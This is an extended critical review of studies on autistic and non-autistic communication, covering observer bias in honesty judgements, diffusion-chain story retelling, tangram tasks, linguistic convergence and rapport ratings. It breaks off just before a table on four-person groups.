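Observers showed their own bias when they rated the men individually. They thought autistic men more awkward and less likeable, trustworthy and intelligent, whichever kind of partner they had. They were also harsher than the men's conversation partners, rating likeability 0.57 points lower on a four-point scale for autistic men and 0.31 points lower for non-autistic men. Talking to someone may soften a judgement, but the partners may also have been polite about a man they had just met, and Jones and colleagues did not design the study to separate these possibilities.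 Observers also thought a man slightly less intelligent if his partner was autistic, but less awkward, perhaps by contrast with his partner.

### What relatives expected of each other

Strangers judge a person mostly by their manner, whereas relatives have known them for years and usually know about the diagnosis. In *Perspective-taking is two-sided*, Heasman and Gillespie (2017) recruited 22 people who had a diagnosis of Asperger's syndrome, now part of the autism diagnosis, or were awaiting assessment for it. Each took part with a relative, in all but one case a parent. Both rated themselves and each other from 0 to 5 on twelve topics, including handling criticism, small talk and making decisions, and then predicted how the other would rate them.

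| | Average rating of self | Average rating expected from the other | Average rating received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic participants | 2.75 | 2.30 | 2.29 |
| Relatives | 4.06 | 3.80 | 3.87 |

The autistic participants expected their relatives to rate them lower than they rated themselves, and on average their predictions were almost exactly right. Like a child who passes the Sally and Anne test, they could represent a view they did not share. Their relatives' predictions were nearly as close. Matching averages do not show that each person predicted well, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The autistic participants' predictions were clearly wrong on one topic (adapting routines), and the relatives' were clearly wrong on two (handling criticism and thinking about consequences). Nobody measured the abilities being rated, so the ratings cannot show who was right about them.

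The two sides differed more in whom they blamed. When asked to talk through their predictions, 95% of relatives attributed a difference of view at least once to the other person's limited grasp of other perspectives, compared with 48% of autistic participants. Three-quarters of relatives, but no autistic participants, described a complete inability to see another point of view. Autistic participants were more likely to name themselves as a cause (62%, compared with 40% of relatives). Relatives explained their ratings more often, which gave them more chances to blame the other person, but that cannot account for why fewer of them blamed themselves.

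One woman predicted that her autistic relative would give her 1 out of 5 for thinking about consequences, because "he only thinks about himself really". He gave her 4 and said she makes sure people understand her as she intends. Another relative made a similar but smaller mistake and gave autism as the reason. Here a belief about autism seems to have caused the misreading. Heasman and Gillespie suspect that such beliefs stop relatives from looking for other explanations, though they infer this from interviews and did not test it. But one relative said that learning about Asperger's had made it easier to understand the autistic person and be patient.

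### Suspicion of people who tell the truth

Researchers can check judgements of honesty against the truth, which they can't do with judgements of likeability. In *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility*, Lim, Young and Brewer (2021) told autistic and non-autistic adults not to take an envelope said to hold $20, then left them in a room with it. Another researcher then interviewed them on film about the money, and they truthfully denied taking it. Online, 1,410 raters each watched one of the 59 interviews and rated either how truthful or how credible the speaker was. On a scale from 2 to 12, they judged the 30 autistic speakers 0.86 points more deceptive on average than the 29 non-autistic speakers. Raters also scored the autistic speakers lower for competence and character, but not for how caring they seemed.

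Other studies have found mixed results on trust. Observers in the Alkhaldi and Jones studies trusted autistic people less, but the students in Sasson's study did not. Lim and colleagues also describe an experiment by Maras, Crane and colleagues in which mock jurors found autistic witnesses as credible as non-autistic ones. Those witnesses were recalling a staged first-aid incident and had no obvious reason to lie about it. Someone questioned about missing money is more likely to be suspected of lying, and an unusual manner may then seem to confirm the suspicion.

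People in many countries believe that liars fidget and avoid eye contact, although research has not found either to be a reliable sign of lying. Clinicians associate both with autism, so Lim and colleagues expected them to explain why raters found autistic speakers more deceptive. Coders measured how much each speaker looked away and made repetitive movements, and noted one-sided conversation, overly literal answers and flat expression. Autistic speakers looked away 35% of the time and non-autistic speakers 29%, but this difference was not significant. No other coded behaviour differed significantly between the groups, and none explained the difference in ratings. Of the raters who judged truthfulness, 28% mentioned the speaker's gaze as a reason, but speakers who looked away more did not get worse ratings, so people may not know what makes them suspicious.

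Six trainee psychologists also watched the interviews, without knowing the study's purpose, and rated how likely each speaker was to have any mental health or developmental condition. They gave autistic speakers higher scores, and the other raters judged speakers with higher scores to be less competent and of worse character. The link between these scores and perceived deception was weaker and could be due to chance. The trainees had evidently noticed something that the coders missed, perhaps a combination of small cues. Differences in background may also have contributed, since all the non-autistic speakers were university students, while the autistic speakers came from a research register and a psychology practice.

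Behaviour does make some difference when experimenters vary it directly. In Lim, Young and Brewer (2022), *Atypical behaviours found in some mental health conditions negatively affect judgments*, 392 raters judged actors more negatively when the actors looked away, moved about, talked at length or showed little emotion. In the three experiments in *The Effect of Autistic Behaviors on Evaluations of Deception* (2022), people seemed more deceptive and less credible when they displayed autistic behaviours, but the effects were weak.

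Researchers may have been looking for the wrong behaviours. Logos, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *The Behavioral Presentation of Autistic Adults in a Forensic Interview*, note that the diagnostic criteria derive mainly from how autism appears in children. They also describe a study of job interviews in which observers found autistic candidates more monotonous and less composed. Non-autistic candidates seemed more confident on video than in a transcript, but autistic candidates did not, much as in Sasson's auditions. In another study that Logos and colleagues cite, autistic suspects were more likely to leave out details that could have proved their innocence, which might mislead even a listener who ignored their manner.

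### How often autistic people deceive

The available studies do not suggest that autistic people lie more than others. In *Differences in naturalistic deception between autistic and neurotypical individuals* (2025), Bharadwaj, Sweller and colleagues at Macquarie University in Australia reviewed 16 studies with 430 autistic and 430 non-autistic participants and pooled the results of ten. Autistic participants deceived significantly less in hide-and-seek tasks, in which a player gains by misleading an opponent about where something is. The groups did not differ significantly in temptation tasks, in which a researcher forbids someone to look at an object, leaves the room and later asks whether they looked. The studies varied too much for the researchers to test whether age, gender or the experimenter's neurotype affected the results.

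The tasks may differ in how much planning they require. A child can deny having looked with one word. According to *Deceptive behaviour in autism*, an earlier review, between 50% and 93% of autistic children in small studies looked and then lied about it. In three studies, however, fewer autistic than non-autistic children kept up the lie by pretending not to know what the object was when the researcher asked.

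Autistic adults can deceive, so a juror would also be mistaken to believe that they cannot lie. van Tiel, Deliens and colleagues (2020), in *Strategic Deception in Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, had adults play a computerised deception game. Autistic players deceived less often than non-autistic players at first but learned faster, and were as likely to deceive overall. In *Autistic adults’ inclination to lie in everyday situations*, autistic adults reported a slightly weaker inclination to lie than non-autistic adults, but the difference was not significant.

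### Disclosing a diagnosis

After the raters had judged the interviews about the envelope, Lim and colleagues asked them to rate every speaker again, autistic or not, as if they had learned that the person was autistic. The gap in perceived deception between autistic and non-autistic speakers fell from 0.86 points to 0.20, and neither this gap nor the one in character remained significant. Autistic speakers still seemed less competent, by 1.57 points on a scale from 5 to 35, compared with 2.49 before.

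Lim and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Harold Kelley's discounting principle. Once people know of one cause for odd behaviour, other causes seem less likely. Raters who know that a man is autistic can attribute his lack of eye contact with the interviewer to autism rather than guilt. But knowing he is autistic does not make him seem more competent, and the description that raters read, which listed difficulties, may have lowered their expectations. Some raters may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, because they had just judged someone and then received a reason to reconsider.

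Experiments that tell only some participants that a person is autistic avoid that problem. In one experiment summarized by Lim and colleagues, mock jurors who knew that a defendant was autistic thought him more honest and less guilty. Jurors who did not know said that his aggressive behaviour, body language and averted gaze made him seem deceptive. Alkhaldi and colleagues report that Sasson and Morrison likewise found that first impressions of autistic people improved considerably after disclosure.

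However, disclosing a diagnosis does not remove the reaction to a person's manner. *Participants Over-Estimate How Helpful They Are in a Two-Player Game Scenario* (Heasman and Gillespie, 2019) cites evidence that raters who knew of the diagnosis still judged autistic people less favourably than non-autistic people falsely labelled autistic. Since both groups had the same label, the label cannot explain the difference.

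Heasman and Gillespie's experiment kept the partner's behaviour the same and changed only the label. They told 255 online players that they would steer a ball through mazes with another person, but the partner was a program that followed the same route every time. Before the game, players received a message in which their supposed partner said they found it tricky to balance several tasks. Some players read that this was because the partner was autistic, others read that the partner was dyslexic, and the rest got no explanation. In the third maze, the partner wandered off and left the player locked in a prison. In the fourth, the partner was locked in, and the player could free them straight away or collect a gold cube first.

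Players who believed their partner was autistic rated its intelligence higher than players who had not read about a diagnosis did. They also reported more strongly that the message had made them helpful, and 48% said it had made them more patient, confident or understanding, compared with 18% of the no-diagnosis group. But the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they freed their partner first (p = .077), and players who thought they were more helpful were no more likely to have done so. Heasman and Gillespie conclude that people may overestimate how much they help an autistic partner.

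That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. A single choice in one maze is a crude measure of helpfulness that could easily have missed a real difference. The paper's text also contradicts its table on whether the autism group or the dyslexia group helped most. Heasman and Gillespie worry that a manager who already feels helpful may refuse an autistic employee's request for adjustments at work. This is plausible, but a manager's decision has costs and consequences that a short game with a stranger does not.

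## Passing on a story and describing figures

The people in a film cannot answer a viewer's questions or adjust to the viewer, so other researchers have put people in a room together and measured how much information they pass on. The best-known of these experiments use a diffusion chain, which works like the party game Telephone. A researcher tells a story to one person, who tells it to a second, who tells it to a third, and the researchers count how many details remain at each step.

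A chain can be all autistic, all non-autistic, or alternate between the two. On the deficit account, autistic chains should lose the most information, because both people at every step have difficulty communicating, and mixed chains should fall in between. On the mismatch account, mixed chains should lose the most.

### Nine chains and a story about a bear

Crompton, Ropar and colleagues (2020), in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*, tested 72 adults in Edinburgh, divided into three autistic, three non-autistic and three mixed chains of eight people. The groups had similar ages, education and IQ. A researcher read the first person in each chain a surreal story about a bear. The story had 30 scorable details and was not about social life. The researcher then left, and the first person told the story to the second, who told it to the third, and so on until the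 eighth person told it aloud alone. Participants knew which kind of chain they were in.

People in non-autistic chains passed on 12.4 details on average, people in autistic chains 13.0, and people in mixed chains 8.9. Autistic people seemed to share a story with one another as well as non-autistic people did, and people passed on fewer details only when the two groups mixed, as the mismatch account predicts.

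Crompton and colleagues described the result as a steeper decline in the mixed chains, but the straight lines they fitted to the scores do not show one. The table shows the number of details those lines imply for the first and last person.

| | First person | Eighth person | Details lost on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic chains | 20.0 | 4.9 | 15.1 |
| Autistic chains | 20.2 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
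| Mixed chains | 14.5 | 3.4 | 11.1 |

Mixed chains started well behind and then lost fewer details than the others, perhaps because they had fewer left to lose. The initial gap also appears in the first tellers' actual scores, which were 25, 20 and 19 details in the non-autistic chains and 23, 15 and 15 in the mixed chains. All six first tellers had heard the story from the researcher, and all were non-autistic, because every mixed chain began with a non-autistic person. The gap averaged 3.7 details before any autistic person had retold the story, and 3.5 across all eight positions.

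Crompton and colleagues noticed the slow start and suggested that a non-autistic teller who knows the listener is autistic may feel anxious, or may simplify the story to be helpful. If so, the problem between the two groups was closer to nerves or condescension than to misunderstanding. But the scores would have been the same if two of the three people who opened the mixed chains had a poor memory for the story.

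To allow for this, the researchers recalculated each score as a percentage of what the first person in that chain had passed on. The averages were 64% in autistic chains, 59% in non-autistic chains and 52% in mixed ones, and they reported that mixed chains were significantly worse than both. A plain comparison of the three groups, using the published averages and standard deviations, would not be significant, so their test presumably also adjusted for position in the chain.

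A more serious problem is that the analysis treated all 72 people as independent, although nobody in a chain can pass on a detail they never heard. If the second person leaves out five details, the six people after them never hear those details, and the analysis counts one lapse seven times. The study had closer to nine observations than 72, with three in each condition.

*Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reports a reanalysis of the 2020 data, done while planning a larger study, that used the chain as the unit of analysis. Chain type had an effect size (partial η²) of 0.52, so it accounted for about half of the variation between chains. That is a large effect, but with only nine chains the usual test for such a design would give a p value of about .11, so the 2020 result justified a larger experiment but not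 a firm conclusion.

### The larger study

The first sample was small and came from one area (Salvesen Mindroom Research Centre, 2024). For the new study, the researchers tested 311 adults, 154 of them autistic, in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. The journal had accepted their plan in August 2022, before they collected the data, so they could not choose their hypotheses or main analysis after seeing the results.

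The researchers ran 54 chains, 18 of each kind. They planned six people for each chain because few details had reached the seventh and eighth people in 2020. Each chain passed on two passages with 30 details each, a new surreal story and a factual text on an obscure scientific subject. The first person heard them from a man on video instead of a researcher in the room. Half of the mixed chains now began with an autistic person. About two-thirds of the participants knew what kind of chain they were in, as participants had in 2020, and the others did not.

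Chain type made no significant difference to how much of either passage people passed on. A non-significant result can mean that there is no difference or that the study was too small to find one, so the researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the same data. One model included chain type and its interactions with other variables, and a simpler one left them out. The data were 7.91 times as probable under the simpler model for the story, and 125 times as probable for the factual text.

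If the two models are considered equally likely at the start, the story results alone raise the probability of the simpler one to about 89% (7.91 divided by 8.91), and the factual results alone raise it to about 99%. These figures depend on the range of differences the richer model allowed for, and the researchers used their software's default setting. A model that allows for large differences is less well supported when the actual difference is tiny. The Bayes factors are therefore good evidence against a penalty as big as the one in 2020, but they do not rule out a loss of half a detail.

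Chains lose the most details at the beginning, so the researchers related the score to the logarithm of a person's position. For the story, the fitted slope in non-autistic chains was a loss of 5.29 details per unit of the natural logarithm. This gives a loss of 5.29 × ln 6, or about 9.5 of the 30 details, between the first person and the sixth. Of these, 3.7 are lost between the first person and the second, and only about one between the fifth and the sixth. The same calculation for the factual text gives a loss of 8.2 details.

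Autistic chains lost details of the story faster. Their slope was steeper by 1.73, which means about 3.1 more details lost by the sixth person, for a total loss of 12.6. Nobody had predicted this interaction, and it was barely significant (p = .042). The confidence interval for the extra loss runs from 0.2 to 6 details. The researchers looked at two kinds of chain and two passages, which makes four such tests. If there were no real differences, the chance of at least one test falling below .05 would be nearly one in five. They reported no such effect for the factual text.

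This is weak evidence that autistic chains do worse, but it is in the direction the deficit account predicts. Crompton and colleagues say little about it in their discussion and conclude that autistic and non-autistic chains did not differ in accuracy. That is a fair summary of the study as a whole, though the story data support it less clearly.

The scores also leave out distortions, such as a blue windmill that turns into a blue castle. The researchers had planned to count these, but dropped the measure because their coders agreed less than 60% of the time on what to count. A chain in which people often changed the story could therefore score much like one in which they forgot it. The scorers knew which kind of chain they were scoring, although two of them working separately gave almost identical scores.

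The new findings confirm only half of the earlier study's results, although the University of Edinburgh announced in *Study sheds light on how autistic people communicate* (2025) that they "confirm" the earlier findings. Autistic adults again passed on information to one another about as well as non-autistic adults did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that autistic people communicate badly whoever they are with. But the earlier study mattered to the double empathy debate because of its result for mixed chains, which did not replicate. Crompton and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that the new result "contrasts with prior findings".

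### Why the mixed chains did better the second time

Crompton and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the new participants were more varied. They differed widely in age, ethnicity and IQ, and about a quarter of the autistic participants had identified themselves as autistic without a clinical diagnosis. Two people of the same neurotype may have little else in common, and a shared gender or background may matter more to a conversation than a shared neurotype.

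This could explain part of the change, but such differences arise in all three types of chain. They make scores noisier, which would make a mismatch effect harder to see without removing it. The researchers had also allowed for a smaller effect by running simulations that cut the 2020 estimates by a third. In these, just over 45 chains were enough to detect the interaction between chain type and position 95% of the time. The simulations let chains differ in where they started but not in how fast they lost details, so the real power was probably somewhat lower. Adding IQ, gender and ethnicity to the analysis did not change the results, but this is only a partial test because it accounts for each person's own characteristics and not for whether neighbours in a chain shared them.

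Another suggestion is masking, or hiding autistic behaviour to fit in. The participants in 2025 were on average about nine years younger than those in 2020, and autistic people report masking less as they get older. The younger autistic participants may therefore have worked harder to suit their non-autistic partners, so that more of the story was passed on. The researchers did not measure masking, so they could not test this. Masking could also have explained the opposite result, since a person who is busy monitoring their own face and voice has less attention for a story.

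They also point out that retelling a passage is mostly one-way, while real conversations go back and forth. This is a good reason not to conclude that autistic and non-autistic people understand each other well in daily life. But it cannot explain why the two studies disagree, because the task in the 2020 study was also one-way.

Alternatively, the 2020 result may have been largely due to chance, which fits the facts at least as well. The study had three mixed chains, and in two of them the first person passed on only half the story.

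### How the participants felt about it

After each task, participants rated how enjoyable, easy, successful, friendly and awkward the conversation had been, once for the person who told them the passage and once for the person they told it to. These five ratings measure rapport, or how well people felt they got on.

In the 2020 study, people in mixed chains reported lower rapport than people in non-autistic chains, both with the person they had listened to and with the person they had told the story to. The comparison with autistic chains was less clear. For ratings of the person they had listened to, the data were 5.86 times as probable under a difference between autistic and mixed chains as under no difference, just below the researchers' threshold of 6. For ratings of the person they had told the story to, the factor was 0.57, which slightly favours no difference.

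The 2025 ratings ran from 0 to 500. The table shows how far autistic and mixed chains fell below non-autistic ones.

| | Autistic chains | Mixed chains |
|---|---|---|
| Rapport as teller | 33.3 lower (p = .002) | 35.8 lower (p = .001) |
| Rapport as listener | 20.8 lower (p = .06) | 22.3 lower (p = .04) |

In their discussion, Crompton and colleagues write that listeners in both autistic and non-autistic chains had higher rapport than those in mixed chains, and that people preferred learning from someone of the same neurotype. They add that autistic people "particularly enjoyed talking to other autistic people". The table does not support either statement. Listeners' rapport scores in autistic and mixed chains differed by 1.5 points on a 500-point scale, and tellers' scores by 2.5 points. Listeners in autistic chains seem to differ from those in mixed chains because two p values fell on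 either side of .05. In their results section, the researchers call the difference between autistic and mixed chains negligible.

The ratings may still show a mismatch effect. Autistic people may give lower ratings whoever they are with, for instance because they have learned to expect little after years of awkward encounters. Half of the people in a mixed chain are autistic, so with no mismatch effect the mixed chains should fall halfway between the other two. For tellers, halfway is about 17 points below the non-autistic chains, and mixed chains were 36 points below. The remaining 19 points would be the mismatch effect, with a rough 95% interval from 1 to 37. For listeners, the same calculation gives 12 points, and the interval includes zero. An effect of 19 points is under 4% of the scale, and nobody planned this comparison in advance, but it is closer to what Milton's theory predicts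 than anything in the story scores.

The researchers also expected people in mixed chains to warm to each other between the first task and the second. They did not find this, but a second short retelling gives people little chance to get to know each other.

Knowing the partner's diagnosis made a small difference. People who did not know what kind of chain they were in gave ratings 18 points lower as tellers (p = .054) and 20 points lower as listeners (p = .04). This resembles the earlier finding that strangers judge autistic people more kindly after learning of the diagnosis, but it may have another cause. The informed participants came from every kind of chain, and included non-autistic people who learned only that their partners were also non-autistic. Perhaps people are more comfortable when they know something about the other person.

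Crompton and colleagues say that knowing the diagnosis had a negligible effect on how much of the passages survived, but this is uncertain. The Bayes factors for leaving the effect out of the model were 0.85 for the story and 0.41 for the factual text. Both are below 1, so the data slightly favoured keeping it in.

### Teaching someone to make a dog

Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, had chains of people pass on a skill instead of a story. The first person watched a video of a researcher twisting a puzzle toy made of 24 wedges into the shape of a dog. They practised for a minute and then had up to three minutes to show the next person how to do it. The score was the percentage of wedges in the right position. The three sites, the dates and the ages of the 310 participants match those of the 2025 story experiment, so this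 study evidently tested almost all the same people on a second kind of task rather than using an independent sample.

Accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points with each person, and chain type again made no significant difference. The estimated gap was 8.7 points between autistic and non-autistic chains (p = .06) and 6.7 points between mixed and non-autistic chains (p = .14). Mixed chains therefore scored between the two same-neurotype groups, whereas they should have scored below both if a mismatch in neurotype reduced accuracy.

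Participants also rated how fully they had done the task and how pleased they were with their performance. Neither these ratings nor the difference between them and the actual scores depended on the type of chain. People in autistic chains did not underrate themselves, although Wilks and colleagues had expected them to. Being told about the other participants' diagnoses had no significant effect.

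Wilks and colleagues suggest that mixed chains did well because the task required less language, so differences in how autistic and non-autistic people talk were less likely to cause trouble. This explanation is reasonable on its own, but it doesn't account for the same participants showing no mixed-chain penalty with a story, which is entirely language. The toy is also a weaker test of communication than the story, because someone who receives a muddled demonstration may still find the right shape by twisting the pieces, while nobody can guess a missing detail of a surreal story.

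### Finding words for shapes that have no name

Retelling a story takes little cooperation, because the listener can sit quietly and remember. Psychologists who study conversation often use a more demanding task, which Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs described in 1986. Two people have the same set of abstract figures, such as tangrams made of geometric shapes. One person, the director, knows the right order or the right figure and has to explain it to the other, the matcher. The matcher can ask questions. The figures have no names, so the pair must invent some. A director might begin with "the one that looks like a skater with one leg out behind", which the pair shortens to "the skater" after a few rounds. Researchers measure how quickly and accurately the pair finishes and how many words they use.

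This task comes closer than a diffusion chain to what Milton was describing, since he thought people construct the meaning of a situation together. If autistic and non-autistic people see different things in a figure, or if one gives hints the other does not notice, mixed pairs should take longer to agree on a name.

Geelhand, Papastamou and colleagues (2024) gave the task to 23 autistic, 23 non-autistic and 21 mixed pairs of adults. Partners were matched by sex and did not know each other's neurotype. The pairs worked online, once by typing and once by speaking without video. Non-autistic pairs finished faster than both autistic and mixed pairs, whichever way they communicated. Sharing a neurotype gave autistic pairs no clear advantage over mixed pairs.

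Mismatch may still have played a part. If each autistic person slowed a pair down by the same amount, autistic pairs should have been slower than mixed ones. If mixed pairs were just as slow, mismatch may have slowed them further, or a pair may go at the pace of its slower member. Speed is also only one measure of success, and some people may take longer because they check that the other person has understood.

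In mixed pairs, autistic directors used more words than non-autistic directors. The participants could not see each other and did not know whom they were talking to, and the difference appeared even in typed messages. Geelhand and colleagues infer that autistic adults communicate differently when they and their partner are mismatched, even if nobody has told them so. The autistic directors may have added detail because their partners seemed not to follow. A matcher who asks more questions would also get the director to say more, so the non-autistic partners may be part of the cause.

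This study measured time and words, not accuracy, and the autistic pairs were slow too. Other researchers have wrongly cited it as evidence that mixed pairs communicate less accurately than both kinds of same-neurotype pair.

*Communication Efficiency in Autism is Unaffected by Neurotype Match*, a later preprint, describes a design that better separates the effect of the pairing from the effect of the individuals. Each of 62 adults did the task twice, once with a partner of the same neurotype and once with a partner of the other, so a person who is slow with everybody would be slow in both conditions and would not create a false difference between them. The researchers obtained data from 14 autistic, 14 non-autistic and 30 mixed pairs. All three kinds of pair became more efficient from round to round. The researchers had expected same-neurotype pairs to be more efficient than mixed ones,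 but they were not. With 14 pairs of each same-neurotype kind, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage. Even so, the result is some evidence against the mismatch account, which should hold in this sort of cooperative task.

Early data on teenagers are closer to the deficit account. Bašnáková, Poncelet-Romaneli and colleagues (2026), in *Dialog-driven conceptual alignment in autistic, non-autistic, and mixed adolescent dyads*, presented results from 28 pairs aged 14 to 17. Autistic pairs chose correctly 89.4% of the time, mixed pairs 94.2% and non-autistic pairs 97.1% (p = .025 for the difference among the three). If mismatch had no effect, mixed pairs would be expected to score halfway between the other two groups, at 93.3%, and they did slightly better than that. Autistic pairs also had to stop and repair misunderstandings more often. The samples are very small, with eight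 non-autistic pairs, and the researchers were still collecting data.

The same pairs sped up at similar rates regardless of neurotype, and autistic pairs did not use a narrower set of descriptions. Bašnáková and colleagues also asked each teenager to rate how similar the figures looked, before and after the conversation. Afterward, teenagers who had talked to each other gave more similar ratings than those who had done the task with different partners (p = .013). Talking about the figures had apparently changed how they saw them. A weaker effect in mixed pairs would be unusually direct evidence for what Milton called a gap between lifeworlds, but the interim data are not yet enough to establish whether the effect is weaker.

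### Coming to talk alike

People who talk to each other tend to pick up each other's words, grammar and tone of voice, which linguists call entrainment, convergence or accommodation. Researchers have often reported that autistic people do this less, especially with tone of voice. According to a review in Fletcher, Culbertson and Rabagliati (2025), *Neuro-identity mixing impacts linguistic accommodation and regularisation*, autistic people seem to converge about as much as non-autistic people in grammar and meaning, while results for word choice are mixed. Most of these studies paired autistic people, usually children, with a partner who was presumably non-autistic. The non-autistic participants had partners like themselves, so the comparison couldn't separate the effects of being autistic from those of talking to someone different.

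Jameson and Bean (2025), in *Implications of Linguistic Convergence and Divergence*, avoided this by studying 33 autistic and 37 non-autistic adults in matched and mixed pairs. The pairs met by video call, played Twenty Questions and identified tangrams. Over the whole conversation, the sentence structures of autistic partners grew more alike than those of non-autistic partners, though the difference was not significant in either task alone. Both autistic and non-autistic people reported better rapport when their grammar converged more. The meanings of what people said drifted apart in mixed pairs and did not change significantly in matched ones.

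Jameson and Bean take this as support for the double empathy theory. The grammar result counts against the idea that autistic people cannot adapt to a partner. The drift in meaning is harder to interpret, because it might reflect either a failure to find common ground or two people contributing different ideas to the same problem. Convergence measures how people talk, and further evidence is needed to show that people who sound alike also understand each other.

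That further evidence is limited. Poursoroush, Buder and Jameson (2026), in *Turn-Taking Transitions in Conversations*, examined 34 pairs who had described tangrams in the same way. In each turn, one person described a figure and the other had to pick it out of four. Conversational timing differed between the kinds of pair, but features such as overlapping speech and short signs of attention mostly did not predict how accurately or quickly a pair finished. This suggests that a conversation can run less smoothly without losing much information.

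Fletcher and colleagues tested whether believing that a partner has a different neurotype is enough to reduce convergence. They taught 160 adults a small artificial language online, with an optional word to mark that there was only one animal. During training, that word appeared in a third of the sentences where it could have. The participants then played a picture game with a program they thought was another person. The program's introduction listed two hobbies, followed by either a statement that it was autistic or a remark about its pets. During the game, the program used the optional word every time, and the researchers measured how far participants came to do the same.

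They conclude that both groups converged less with a partner of the other neurotype, and that the difference was larger for autistic people. In the game itself, though, their estimates imply that almost all of the effect came from the autistic participants. The odds that a non-autistic person would use the word rose about 13-fold whether or not the partner had mentioned autism. For autistic people, the odds rose roughly 80-fold when the partner claimed to be autistic and 11-fold when it did not.

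The program behaved identically in both conditions, so a difference in communication style cannot explain this. But autistic participants counted as mismatched if their partner had said nothing about neurotype, so some may not have thought of the partner as non-autistic. Those in the matched condition may instead have warmed to a stranger who was open about being autistic, and copied that person's way of speaking as a result. If so, the experiment is better evidence of affinity between autistic people than of a barrier between autistic and non-autistic people.

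## Rapport in pairs and groups

Experiments on accuracy cannot settle whether people get on better within their neurotype, because two people can enjoy a conversation while each misjudges what the other thinks. In the 311-person chain study, rapport was about the same in mixed and autistic chains, but retelling a passage gives people little chance to get on well or badly. Other researchers have asked people to rate freer conversations and shared tasks.

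### Ratings by participants and observers

Crompton, Sharp and colleagues (2020), in *Neurotype-Matching, but Not Being Autistic, Influences Self and Observer Ratings*, used the 72 adults from the first chain study, who had built a tower from spaghetti and modelling clay and twisted a puzzle toy into animal shapes, as well as retelling the story about the bear. After each task, both members of a pair rated their rapport on the same five scales as in the later chain study, giving a score out of 500.

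Across the three tasks combined, non-autistic pairs reported the most rapport, autistic pairs somewhat less and mixed pairs the least. Rapport ratings averaged 407 among people with a partner of their own neurotype and 351 among people in mixed pairs. The deficit account predicts the least rapport in autistic pairs, but they reported more than mixed pairs did. However, autistic people gave lower ratings overall than non-autistic people (370 and 407), so the results do not rule out either account.

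The analysis treated linked observations as independent, as it did for the story results from these chains. Most people belonged to two pairs, and each chain came to the laboratory on a different day, so one irritable person or a badly organised day could affect several pairs at once. Participants also knew which kind of chain they were in.

The researchers then showed short videos of 18 of these people talking in pairs to 39 autistic and 39 non-autistic observers, who did not know which speakers were autistic. Each observer watched two minutes each of an autistic pair, a non-autistic pair and a mixed pair. The average rapport scores they gave were 364 for autistic pairs, 332 for non-autistic pairs and 275 for mixed pairs. Autistic and non-autistic observers gave similar ratings, so autistic people could apparently tell a comfortable conversation from a strained one by watching it.

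However, there were only three films of each kind, and the three autistic pairs may have happened to get on unusually well. When Jones and colleagues showed non-autistic observers 43 conversations, the observers instead rated non-autistic pairs highest.

### First conversations between strangers

*Social Cognition, Social Skill, and Social Motivation Minimally Predict Social Interaction Outcomes* (Morrison, DeBrabander and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of 67 autistic and 58 non-autistic men in Texas. Each man talked to a stranger for five minutes, with no task except to get to know him. The researchers did not tell the men whether their partners were autistic, though it came up in six conversations. The study complements the Edinburgh one, in which the participants were mostly women and knew whether their partners were autistic.

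*Outcomes of real-world social interaction for autistic adults* (2019) reported that both autistic and non-autistic partners found autistic men more awkward, less attractive and less warm than non-autistic men. If a mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people were the only problem, autistic partners should not have shared this judgement. But while non-autistic men were keener to meet a non-autistic partner again than an autistic one, autistic men leaned slightly the other way. They also said they had told autistic partners more about themselves than non-autistic ones. Apparently, autistic men could find a partner awkward and still be willing to meet him again.

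Morrison and colleagues also tested how well the men matched faces, named emotions and recognised lies and sarcasm in filmed scenes. Autistic men scored lower on average, but their scores barely predicted how their conversations went. In mixed pairs, only the non-autistic men's social abilities predicted any outcomes. A dissertation on the same men, *Individual and Relational Social Impairments in Adults With Autism Spectrum Disorder*, reports that non-autistic men who did better on the tests thought more highly of their conversations with autistic partners, but those partners found them more awkward. With so many measures, a few links could arise by chance. Still, a test that favours skill in non-autistic manners may poorly predict how an autistic person will experience someone.

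The dissertation also reports that autistic men predicted more accurately than non-autistic men whether their partners would want to meet them again. This may show insight into how others saw them. But a man who has learned to expect little interest will often be right when people are not very interested, even if he reads nothing in his partner's face.

### Knowing the partner's neurotype

A later study of first conversations, *Diagnostic status influences rapport and communicative behaviours in dyadic interactions* (Efthimiou, Lewis and colleagues, 2025), did not find lower rapport in mixed pairs. The researchers, several of whom came from the Edinburgh and Texas teams, registered their hypotheses in advance. They recorded 20 autistic, 17 non-autistic and 17 mixed pairs talking for five minutes. Autistic people rated their rapport at 360 out of 500 on average and non-autistic people at 423,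 and the partner's neurotype made no significant difference to either group's ratings.

Their model implies that mixed pairs gave ratings about 5 points higher than same-neurotype pairs, with a 95% interval from 36 points lower to 46 points higher. That interval is compatible with modestly lower ratings in mixed pairs, but not with the 56-point gap found in the 2020 study.

Some of these pairs knew each other's neurotype and others did not, which may help explain the conflict. Autistic pairs gave ratings 91 points higher when they knew, while mixed pairs gave ratings 81 points lower. Among pairs who did not know, autistic pairs reported the least rapport, as the deficit account predicts. Among pairs who knew, the three kinds of pair did not differ significantly. Everyone knew in the 2020 study, so some of autistic pairs' advantage over mixed pairs may have come from learning that they had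 something in common, rather than from a better fit between their ways of talking.

These comparisons use very few people, and apparently only six mixed pairs did not know about the diagnosis. Efthimiou and colleagues attribute the change in mixed pairs to the autistic partner, but the averages they give as evidence cover all 34 people in those pairs, both autistic and non-autistic. Knowledge of a diagnosis also cannot explain the Texas results, where non-autistic men preferred non-autistic partners without being told who was autistic.

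### One person among three others

Researchers need groups of at least three to study what it is like to be the odd one out. In *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults*, Foster, Ackerman and colleagues (2025) put 143 adults into 36 groups of four, one of which lost a member before it began. Thirteen groups were all autistic, ten were all non-autistic, seven had one autistic member and six had one non-autistic member. Each participant knew how many people in their group were autistic, but not who they were.

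An experimenter left the group alone for three minutes, supposedly to fetch a set of large Jenga blocks, and then gave them five minutes to build the highest tower they could. Each person then rated their rapport with the group as a whole. The table gives the researchers' estimates on the same 500-point scale, from a model that assumes ratings change linearly with the makeup of the group.

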